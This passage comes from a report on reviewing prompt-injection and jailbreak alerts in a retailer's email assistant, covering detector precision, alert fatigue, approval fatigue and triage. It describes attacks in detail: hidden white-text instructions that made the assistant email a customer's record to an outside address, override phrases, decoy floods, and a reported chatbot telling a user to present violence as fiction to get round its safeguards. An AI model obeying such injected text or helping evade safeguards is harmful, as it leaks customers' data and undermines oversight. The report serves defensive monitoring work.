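| Failed attack | 27% |
| Correct match with a legitimate explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

By the definition of precision used here, at least 27% of the alerts were real attacks. The 0.01% is the share of alerts that belonged to successful attacks, though people often cite it as if the other 99.99% were false alarms. It rests on very few events, since 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database. The centre also runs an unusually open network, so other SOCs may see a different mix.

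Failed attempts appear to be common against AI applications too. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft, participants tried to make a defended email assistant misuse a tool. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second achieved their full goal. Chen and colleagues replayed injections found mostly on real websites against seven agents, and the unmodified attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. At the challenge's success rates, the retailer's 90 true alerts would include fewer than one successful theft a day. However, challenge entries aren't a sample of normal attacks, and a persistent attacker may learn from each failure.

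Ranking alerts by how far the attack got reduces analysts' work more than a more accurate detector would, because these alerts are for real attacks and an accurate detector would still raise them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules cause significantly more work for SOC analysts when they fail to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones.

### Looking for missed attacks

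Missed attacks raise no alert, so an operator has to look for them among the unflagged interactions. With 100 attacks in a million interactions, 99.99% of unflagged interactions would be harmless even if the detector flagged nothing, so a high percentage doesn't show that the detector catches attacks.

One approach is to have people read a random sample of unflagged interactions. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no attack. If a share *m* of the unflagged traffic consists of attacks, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *m*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the share of missed attacks. (A handy approximation is three divided by the sample size.)

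At a 1% false-positive rate, the retailer's detector leaves about 990,000 interactions unflagged each day. The clean sample of 3,000 is still consistent with about 990 missed attacks a day, so the detector might be catching only 90 of 1,080 attacks, a recall of 8%. If it missed ten a day, a sample that size would contain no attacks about 97% of the time. To rule out more than ten missed attacks a day, people would have to read about 300,000 unflagged interactions, drawn over many days, without finding an attack.

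The same approximation applies to claims that a detector raises no false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless tool outputs, but this rules out only false-alarm rates above about 0.9%, and only for similar outputs.

Reading interactions that scored just below the threshold is more efficient than reading purely random samples. If there are 10,000 of these interactions a day and a sample of 3,000 contains no attacks, there are probably no more than about ten missed attacks among the 10,000. But some attacks get very low scores. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a detector called HiddenDetect usually scored a family of jailbreaks lower than harmless prompts. So purely random samples are still worth reading, as are samples chosen by what the application did, such as sessions in which it sent email to a new address.

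Reports from outside the detector also reveal misses. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks with the network alerts from the same days, and four had no relevant alert. Account owners noticed two of those four, and other people or tools found the rest. Such reports give a minimum number of misses, since some attacks may never be noticed.

### Planting test attacks

To measure recall directly, an operator can send its own attacks and count how many the detector flags. The retailer might send its assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions to look up an invented customer and send the record to an address the retailer controls. If the detector flags 180, its recall on such emails is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The retailer learns far more about recall from these 200 emails than from 3,000 random interactions, because every email is an attack.

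*Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) provides a ready-made test for Microsoft's product, with code that sets off the three alerts used in its training workshop. Swift compares it to the EICAR file, a harmless file that people use to check whether antivirus software is working. The test can show that those alerts work, but three examples can't establish what share of possible attack wordings the detector would catch.

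Planted tests measure recall only for the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant. Even among known attacks, recall can vary widely. MTK caught more than 90% of some jailbreak families and almost none of others, so its overall recall depended heavily on the mix of attacks. The retailer should report recall separately for white text, invisible characters, attachments and other languages, and add tests when it learns of new attacks. It should also give the test emails a tag that the detector cannot see, so that staff can remove them from the attack statistics.

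### Setting the threshold

A detector usually gives each input a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alerts. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply a standard formula from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that an interaction is an attack. Ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and reviewing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wasted review. Review is the cheaper choice when

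*p* ≥ cost of a wasted review / (cost of a wasted review + cost of a miss).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a wasted review, the threshold is about 9%, well below the 50% that many classifiers use by default. Suppose that for the retailer a wasted review costs $5, a successful theft costs $500,000, and one missed attack in a hundred succeeds. The average miss then costs $5,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%, so even a queue in which 99% of alerts are false may be worth reviewing.

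The formula needs a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Suppose half the examples a detector learned from were attacks, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that an interaction is an attack. In the retailer's traffic, where harmless interactions outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, the same score means a probability of about 1%. So the operator has to adjust scores to its own traffic, using cases that people have reviewed.

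A team can also compare thresholds by how many extra attacks and false alerts each change brings. Suppose that lowering the retailer's threshold raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% and recall from 70% to 90%. The retailer would catch 20 more attacks a day and review about 9,000 more false alerts, or about 450 for each extra attack. That is worthwhile only if an average missed attack does more harm than 450 wasted reviews, and if the retailer has enough people to do them. If it has too few, the extra alerts will go unread or wear down the reviewers, who may then miss attacks that the detector flagged.

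A missed attack also does more harm when the application has greater reach, so one company-wide threshold makes little sense. Automatic blocking needs its own threshold, usually higher than the one for alerts, because a false alert takes a reviewer five minutes but a false block can stop a customer from getting help.

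## What does a stream of false alerts do to reviewers?

Reviewers who face a steady load of mostly unimportant alerts leave some unopened and judge the rest less well, which security staff call alert fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary security operations centers and from psychology experiments, so it applies to AI applications only by analogy. The main exception is research on coding agents, whose users often have to approve the agent's actions one at a time.

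### Measuring alert fatigue

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define alert fatigue by three quantities:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst marks as malicious. It counts the analyst's errors, whereas the detector's false-positive rate counts the detector's.
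- The uninvestigated rate is the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.
- The fall in decision quality is the analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later time.

A team suffers from alert fatigue when at least one of these three exceeds a limit that suits the organisation. In severe cases, all three often do.

These measures can miss fatigue that leads reviewers to dismiss real attacks. At a detector false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retailer's queue receives about 1,000 false alerts and 90 real ones a day. An exhausted analyst who closed every alert as harmless would be right 92% of the time, with no false positives and no undecided alerts. If the same analyst had got 85% right while working carefully at the start of the shift, their accuracy would have risen as they tired. The retailer therefore also needs to measure the share of real attacks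 its reviewers recognise, which it can do by putting test attacks in their queue.

Few studies measure any of this in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies, and only a small subset come from production use. They describe a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* as the closest to their own. That survey groups the research by how people and software share the work, through automation, augmentation or collaboration.

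### Overload

The simplest problem is that reviewers don't have time to open every alert. If the retailer's team can open 300 of its 1,090 daily alerts, 72% go uninvestigated. If the team picks alerts at random, it will open only about 25 of the 90 real ones. Fresh, attentive analysts with the same limit would do no better. This applies to AI alerts as much as to any others.

The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had nine SOC staff for at least 24,000 network alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. About 65% of the true attacks took more than one analyst to investigate. The investigation after an attack lasted 53 days on average, so a serious case can take analysts away from the alert queue for weeks.

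*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from one lead analyst, who said "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". But the interviews suggest that most of these alarms had correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. *Alert fatigue explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 industry report that puts the false share at 46%. The estimates may differ so much partly because they define false positives differently.

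The interviews show what analysts think of their alarms, but the study didn't measure how well the analysts judged those alarms. Most of the SOCs were in the UK and were outside contractors, which affects the results. Several interviewees said that contractors pass on too many alarms for fear of looking incompetent or being fined. The retailer's own SOC would have less reason to do this.

### Does a noisy queue make people worse at judging?

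Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect reviewers. They recruited participants at a university, some of them from security courses. Participants judged 50 alarms about a user logging in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Participants did not learn the rate or whether their answers were right. The analysis covered 51 people.

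| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The researchers conclude that a lower false-alarm rate would make analysts considerably more accurate, but most of the drop from 80% to 33% comes from the mix of alarms. If the first group had kept its rates of escalating true and false alarms but faced only seven true alarms among 50, about 39% of its escalations would have been true. On average, both groups classified about three quarters of the alarms correctly.

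The slower work is better evidence of harm, since an analyst who needs 40% more time gets through fewer alerts. The experiment doesn't show whether people miss more attacks. The noisier group's average detection rate was 69%, against 78% for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each person in the noisier group had only seven true alarms. Most people also finished the task in less than half an hour, which is too short to show what happens over a shift.

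### Rare attacks are easier to miss

Attacks in that experiment were still fairly common. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are much rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching baggage images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

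*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found the effect in a task closer to the retailer's. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", meaning that as automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. Each person in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

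*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people seem to see them about as well as when they are common, but demand more evidence before reporting them. They may also stop searching sooner. Experience offers little protection, since radiologists and airport security officers show similar patterns to novices.

Reviewers are affected by how rare attacks are in their queue. In the retailer's queue, about one alert in twelve is a real attack, but fewer than one in a thousand is a successful theft. Analysts may therefore learn to recognise injections and close them as failed attempts, and then do the same with one that worked. Reading a trace differs from searching an image, so the laboratory miss rates shouldn't be used as forecasts. But the email experiment makes it likely that the effect also occurs with traces.

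Feedback may affect whether reviewers miss attacks or over-report them. When people sort items into categories and never learn whether they were right, they sometimes widen the rare category and put too many items in it. Analysts could therefore escalate too often if their SOC never tells them how their cases ended, but miss more attacks if it confirms hundreds of their verdicts that an alert was harmless.

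### Distrust of the detector

People also adjust to how often an alarm is right. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people who had been told that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often. This is a poor strategy when misses do serious harm. If the retailer's analysts acted on a random 8% of alerts because 8% are real, they would miss about 92% of the attacks.

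People who can't check alarms tend to accept them all or ignore them all. One incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that he couldn't respect an alarm that came with no explanation of why it fired. Prompt-injection classifiers often give only a score, so analysts need more context to judge each alert.

Distrust of alerts may have contributed to the theft of card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new malware detector raised an alarm and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated it, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action. Target's staff had also disabled the detector's ability to delete malware automatically. Many SOCs do this because they fear a false alarm will disrupt the business.

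### Suppression rules that hide attacks

Analysts who can't keep up may write rules that close whole classes of alert, and those rules stay in effect even after the analysts have rested. Ndichu and colleagues list such blanket suppression among the ways analysts cope, along with skimming by severity, and warn that capable attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

One SOC in Alahmadi and colleagues' study had a customer who sold a "drop table", apparently a kind of folding table. The phrase is also a database command, so every sale triggered an alarm for SQL injection. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

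Suppose the retailer's detector keeps flagging a delivery company's email footer that says "disregard earlier messages". A rule that suppresses every alert containing this phrase would also hide an attacker's email that used it. A safer rule would suppress the alert only when the exact footer came from that company's verified address and the assistant neither opened another customer's record nor sent anything to a new address. The rule should also expire after a few months, so someone has to decide whether it is still needed.

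### Deliberate flooding

An attacker can also create the overload by sending many feints to raise alerts and hiding a real attack among them. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack. In their industrial control example, repeated failed logins to a database keep the operators busy while the attacker slowly changes the temperature of a reactor.

Huang and Zhu simulated a defence that makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that the operator can finish inspecting others. The software learns from the operator's results which categories to play down. It reduced the risk by up to 20%, but was tested only on a model of how operators behave. The simulations also suggested that the most destructive floods would take too many of the attacker's resources. This is less reassuring for AI applications, because a feint can be a short piece of text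 written by a language model.

If someone sent the retailer 2,000 crude injections in an afternoon, its analysts would face almost seven days' work. They might suppress that whole category of alerts, and a better-disguised email could then get through unnoticed. Ranking alerts by how far the attack got offers some protection, because most decoys would rank low. To rank high, they would also have to make the assistant misuse its tools, which is much harder.

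The SOC can also treat the surge itself as an alert. Whoever is assigned that alert should read a sample of the messages and check everything the assistant did during those hours, including in sessions that raised no alert. Grouping by sender alone won't be enough, since an attacker can use many addresses.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask their user for permission before they act, which makes the user a reviewer. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and change files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

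Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users also try to avoid the requests altogether, through settings that act like a blanket suppression rule. About half of users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

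Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

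The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. Even so, the gap is so large that accounting for these possible biases is unlikely to reverse the result.

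In this experiment, keeping the requests as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting users throughout their work. People refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, which would make approving every step even less practical.

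The case for keeping some permission requests is that users know what they wanted. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read a question when it matters to them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

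If the retailer's support staff had to approve every email the assistant sends, they would probably approve the one containing the stolen record along with hundreds of parcel updates. The assistant could instead ask for approval only when it is about to send a customer's data to an address that isn't on that customer's account. The request should name the customer and the address, because staff can't tell from "Allow send_email?" whether the email is safe to send.

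### Which remedies work?

Tuning the detector is one of the best-supported fixes, because researchers have tried it in a working SOC. *Ruling the Unruly* found that network rules cause more work when they match indirect signs of an attack or very general characteristics, or when they don't limit repeated alerts. When a SOC applied the study's design principles, its workload fell without a loss of coverage. The same approach should suit prompt-injection rules, though each operator would have to check that the tuned rules still catch its test attacks.

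Grouping related alerts also reduces the number of decisions reviewers have to make. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had more confidence in alarms that combined several sources, especially when they had written the rules themselves. But reviewers then give one verdict for the whole group, so a mistake can dismiss the alert for a real attack along with the harmless ones.

Feedback from analysts lets a detector's maintainers remove recurring errors, but a verdict alone may not be enough. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A maintainer who receives only "false alarm" doesn't know what to change, so the analyst should mark the text or action that decided the verdict. Analysts also need to be told about changes to the systems they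 monitor. One SOC wasted time on strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had mentioned. The retailer's developers should likewise warn the SOC before they change the assistant's prompts or tools.

The evidence for caseload limits is indirect. The fall in refusals after 50 permission requests suggests that reviewing many requests in a row is risky, but it doesn't show how many alerts an analyst can safely review. A limit leaves the remaining alerts unopened, so the operator has to choose which ones can wait. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards haste and would undermine any limit. Rotating analysts between the queue and other work is a sensible response to this decline in refusals, but none of these studies tested it.

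Simply making people look harder has a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed in visual search, including forced delays and filming the searchers. Studies of adding a second searcher have had mixed results. Planted targets worked better. In one of the paper's experiments, students searched for rare letters, and planted targets with immediate feedback raised their detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, planted targets did not improve detection of a type of target that was never planted.

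For the retailer, this means planting several kinds of attack in the review queue, including successful thefts, and telling the analyst the answer straight after each test. This would take time. If a quarter of the alerts were planted, as in the students' experiment, 75 of the 300 alerts the team can open each day would be tests. The benefit is also uncertain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

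## How does a reviewer decide what happened?

The alert about the late parcel contains a score and a few lines of suspicious text. The retailer's analyst has to find out what the assistant did after reading those lines. A simple method is to follow the text through the application, asking five questions in the order an attack would unfold.

### Following the flagged text

The analyst first asks where the text came from. A user could have typed it, or the assistant could have read it in an email, a retrieved document or a tool's output. It could also be in the operator's instructions, which would mean the attacker had gained access to the configuration. In this case it is in white below the signature of an incoming email. Marketing emails often contain hidden preview text too, so the white lettering alone proves little. The wording is much stronger evidence of an attack, because a customer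 asking about a late parcel has no reason to tell the assistant to fetch someone else's record.

The reviewer next checks whether the model followed the instruction. Running the email through the assistant again would prove little, so CoSAI wants operators to keep the raw output. The saved reply to the sender is a polite message about the parcel. But the model also requested two customer searches, one for the sender and one for a customer whose name appears only in the white text, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

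The analyst then checks which tools ran and with what arguments. A tool call that the model requested may not have succeeded, because the application may have rejected it or the tool may have returned an error. The tool log shows that both searches ran and that the assistant sent two emails. One went to the sender and the other to an address that, again, appears only in the white text. A log with only the tools' names would show two searches and two emails, which is normal for this assistant.

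The analyst must also determine whether data left the company or was changed. An email tool can report success for a message that never arrives, so the analyst also needs logs from the systems around the assistant. The mail server recorded that the outside server accepted the second email, and the saved copy contains the other customer's name, home address and order history. CoSAI also tells investigators to look for any other manipulation of data or the system. The analyst checks whether the assistant edited a record or stored the instruction in its memory, and finds that it did neither.

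Finally, the analyst looks for other affected sessions by searching for the sender, the white text and the outside address. The address is often the best clue, since an attacker can easily reword an instruction but needs somewhere to receive the data. The analyst finds two more emails with the same address in hidden text. The filter removed the text from one, and the model didn't follow it in the other. The sender tried to get a different customer's record with each email, so they probably wanted any data they could get rather than one person's.

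The analyst classified the first email as a successful attack because the assistant followed a stranger's instruction and sent a customer's data out of the company. The analyst could establish this only because the retailer had kept a linked record of the session.

### The possible verdicts

Five verdicts cover most alerts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | There was no attack | A delivery company's footer says "disregard earlier messages" |
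| Blocked attempt | A filter, permission check or other control stopped a real attack | The filter removes the white text before the model reads it |
| Failed attempt | The attack reached the model and no control stopped it, but it achieved nothing | The assistant ignores the white text and answers the parcel question |
| Successful attack | The attacker obtained data, changed something or got a forbidden answer | The assistant emails the record to the outside address |
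| Undetermined | The evidence does not settle what happened | The tool log for that hour is missing |

The analyst should record how far the attack got as well as the verdict, because the verdict alone doesn't determine how urgent the case is. "Blocked attempt", for example, covers both an email that the filter cleaned at the start and a theft that a mail rule stopped at the last moment.

A missing log is not evidence that an attack failed, so the cautious rule for ranking undetermined alerts also applies to the response. Analysts should not close an undetermined case as a failed attempt just because nobody has reported harm. Operators can also count undetermined cases to see which applications need better logs.

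Harm can occur without an attacker. CoSAI's list of incident types includes harmless prompts that produce profane answers and agents that take unexpected actions. If the assistant had emailed the wrong record through an ordinary mistake, the reviewer would be right to mark the alert a "false positive" for an attack, but a customer's data would still have left the company. The review form needs a separate field for harm, because a single verdict field would hide the leak.

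When reviewing a chatbot jailbreak, the reviewer has to decide what counts as a forbidden answer. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, checks whether the response captures the malicious intent and gives a complete, clear and on-topic answer. An operator may want to count incomplete answers too, since they can still help a person who makes a dangerous request.

### What makes the judgement hard

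Text that discusses attacks can mislead reviewers as well as detectors. Suppose a customer forwards a suspicious email to the retailer to ask whether it is genuine, and the email contains an instruction to send out account details. The customer means no harm, but the assistant may still follow the instruction. A reviewer who checks only whether the customer is honest will close the alert without finding out what the assistant did.

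Security testers cause the opposite problem, because they write real attacks with permission. When Appel tested Microsoft's product on his own lab system, the resulting incident attributed a jailbreak to "a malicious user". The operator can list planned tests with their accounts, times and target addresses, and analysts can check alerts against the list. They shouldn't accept a statement in the prompt that a test is authorised, since an attacker can write that too. If a test succeeds, somebody has to fix the weakness, even though the case doesn't belong in the attack statistics.

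An attacker can also spread an attack over many turns, none of which looks alarming. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes this point about dangerous conversations in general, and adds that the pattern may only appear across several conversations. With agents, cause and effect can be far apart. One of CoSAI's examples is an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". A reviewer who read only that turn could not tell whether the agent had malfunctioned or an earlier document had told it to wait for that word.

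Anthropic has used software that summarises the activity of computer-using agents in layers and flags users who may be doing harm. People then review those users, and Anthropic acts if the reviewers confirm a violation. The summaries make long activity manageable, but a reviewer still needs the original steps to check that a summary is right.

Some alerts provide too little context for any of this. In Appel's test, he told the model to keep a secret and then asked for its instructions, which raised no alert. He then told the model to forget its instructions and reveal the secret, which did raise one. The alert showed only the suspicious segment, so an analyst would not have known that the secret was "Spider-Man" or seen the earlier request for instructions, which in a real attack might have been reconnaissance. Without context, a harmless segment can also look like an attack. For example,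 someone might reasonably write "Forget the instructions I gave you before" after changing a delivery address.

### How often do reviewers agree?

Researchers have measured how often people agree on jailbreak labels, mostly to check the automated judges in their experiments. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts independently labelled 100 multi-turn jailbreak conversations and gave identical labels to 91. Agreement was easier because they followed a written rubric and judged only the model's last answer. The paper warns that judging only the last answer can understate attacks that spread harmful content over several replies. *JailMeter* also reports high agreement among its annotators on 100 examples.

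Raw agreement can be misleading when most cases belong to one category. If two of the retailer's analysts each marked a random 95% of alerts as unsuccessful, they would agree on 90.5% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *MultiBreak* (2026), human labels matched those of Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, on 77% of one model's answers, but kappa was only about 0.15.

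Borderline cases are much harder. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had an automated grader judge each response to a jailbreak five times, and one person then labelled 618 of the responses. The person agreed with the grader on 79% of the responses where its five judgements were unanimous. Where they were split, agreement fell to 56%, barely better than chance (kappa 0.01). Carelessness explains little of the disagreement, because when the person later relabelled 124 responses, 93% of the labels stayed the same. The person seems to have applied a different standard from the grader, counting 494 responses as successful attacks when the grader counted 402. Since only one person labelled the responses, the study can't show whether a second would have applied the same standard.

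Judging whether a request was harmless may be harder than judging an answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared an AI judge with human labels on cases chosen to be difficult. They agreed 91% of the time on whether a response fulfilled a dangerous request, but 79% of the time on whether a model had refused a benign one. The two samples had only 80 and 104 responses, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

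These studies cover jailbreaks in test sets and don't measure how often analysts agree about injected emails or an agent's tool calls. Analysts will probably agree more often on whether a record left the company, which they can check in the mail log, than on what the sender of an ambiguous email intended.

### Double review and checks on closed alerts

A second reviewer can catch errors, but if two people read every alert, the retailer's team could handle only 150 a day instead of 300. It makes more sense to reserve double review for cases where a mistake would be serious, such as undetermined cases and any alert that an analyst wants to close even though the assistant used a tool in an unusual way after reading the flagged text. Someone should act to stop a suspected theft without waiting for a second opinion.

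The second analyst should reach a verdict before seeing the first analyst's, and each should cite the evidence for their own. If they disagree, someone who knows the application can decide, and the team can add the case to its written guidelines. Asking the same analyst to look again is a weaker check because they may repeat their mistakes, as the annotator who repeated 93% of the labels presumably did with most of theirs.

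Closed alerts need checking because nobody would otherwise look at them again. Suppose the team closes 280 of its 300 daily alerts without escalating them, and a second analyst rechecks ten at random each day. If the analyst finds no mistakes in 30 days, the 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the rate of wrong closures at about 1%. About 84 of the month's 8,400 closures could still be wrong, and one of them could be a theft. CoSAI recommends that people also sample high-risk operations. For the retailer, this would mean rechecking every closed alert from a session in which the assistant emailed a new address.

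### Microsoft's review of its customers

Operators that rent a model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, have a second set of reviewers at Microsoft, which runs abuse monitoring to find customers whose use of a model may violate its code of conduct. Unlike the retailer's analysts, who judge whether a stranger attacked the assistant, Microsoft judges whether the retailer's account is a source of abuse.

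Classifiers first check prompts and answers for harmful text and images, and assign severity levels. Other software then scores each customer's pattern of usage based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts are likely to produce a high score because they suggest intent.

Microsoft may then sample the flagged prompts and answers for further review, which AI models do by default. People take over when the automated review's confidence is too low in a complex case, or when automated review isn't available. They follow predefined guidelines to confirm or correct the software's classification.

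Only authorised Microsoft employees can do this work. They have to use secure workstations, and a team manager has to approve their access when they need it. Microsoft says they can see only material that the monitoring system has flagged or linked to a possible pattern of abuse, which they look up by request ID. Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area are also located there. These limits protect customers' privacy, but retrieving single requests may make it harder for a reviewer to follow a long conversation.

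If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually has a chance to explain or correct the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. In those cases, or if the customer fails to act, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

The notice goes to the operator rather than the person who typed the prompts, so someone who spends weeks trying to jailbreak the retailer's chatbot could put the retailer's access at risk. The retailer could best defend itself by showing its own verdicts, the session records and the steps it took to block the person. It would have to deal with Microsoft even if it used an OpenAI model, because Microsoft does not make these customers' prompts available to OpenAI.

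Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review and the storage it requires. According to its *Limited access*, they must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Microsoft must approve the request. Automated review may continue. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, and it may ask a customer to accept human review again after signs of serious abuse.

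### Bans and appeals at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI describes a larger role for people. Its April 2026 statement says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, give it a low priority, or dismiss it. However, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that the team "may review flagged content", so it isn't clear that a person reads every flagged conversation.

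OpenAI's rules cover attempts to circumvent its safeguards, so even a failed jailbreak can count against a user. OpenAI may respond with anything from a warning to closing the account, depending partly on severity and past violations. Its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes warnings and blocked answers as typical, and bans as a response to egregious behaviour. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

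Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes them as Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect a particular kind of violation. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes human review as a way to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

The number of bans suggests that software makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 650 people working eight hours every day. Anthropic reported far fewer bans for the second half of 2025.

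| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or judged appeals more generously. Neither figure is an error rate for all bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, and people who think a ban was wrong are presumably more likely to appeal. The totals also include bans for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so they are weak evidence of how accurately Anthropic identifies jailbreaks.

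OpenAI's published figures aren't directly comparable. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data include warnings in the suspensions category and can count several actions against one piece of content.

Both companies let banned users appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs them to a form, which they open by logging in with the banned account. Members of a suspended organisation can also request a review. Operators that use Anthropic's models through its API receive warnings based on violations across their whole account, so they, like Azure customers, may be held responsible for what their users type.

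OpenAI takes appeals through a link in its notice or an online form, and asks for the dates of any suspected break-in. This question is useful to any reviewer because an attacker may have stolen the account.

Individual appeals are a slow way to find a fault that affects many people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a support reply refers to a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 and a later "broader fix". If bans or appeals suddenly jump, someone should check the detector or the enforcement rule before reviewing individual cases.

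### When a provider tells the police

A ban stops someone from using an account, but it may leave other people in danger. This became a public issue after a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The case concerns misuse of a chatbot to prepare violence, not an attack on the application.

MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) mentions an earlier ban on the shooter's account. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the shooter's conversations but failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). *Mother Jones* magazine reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction (The Canadian Press, 2026). The magazine did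 not describe its sources. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported that the journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI in late September.

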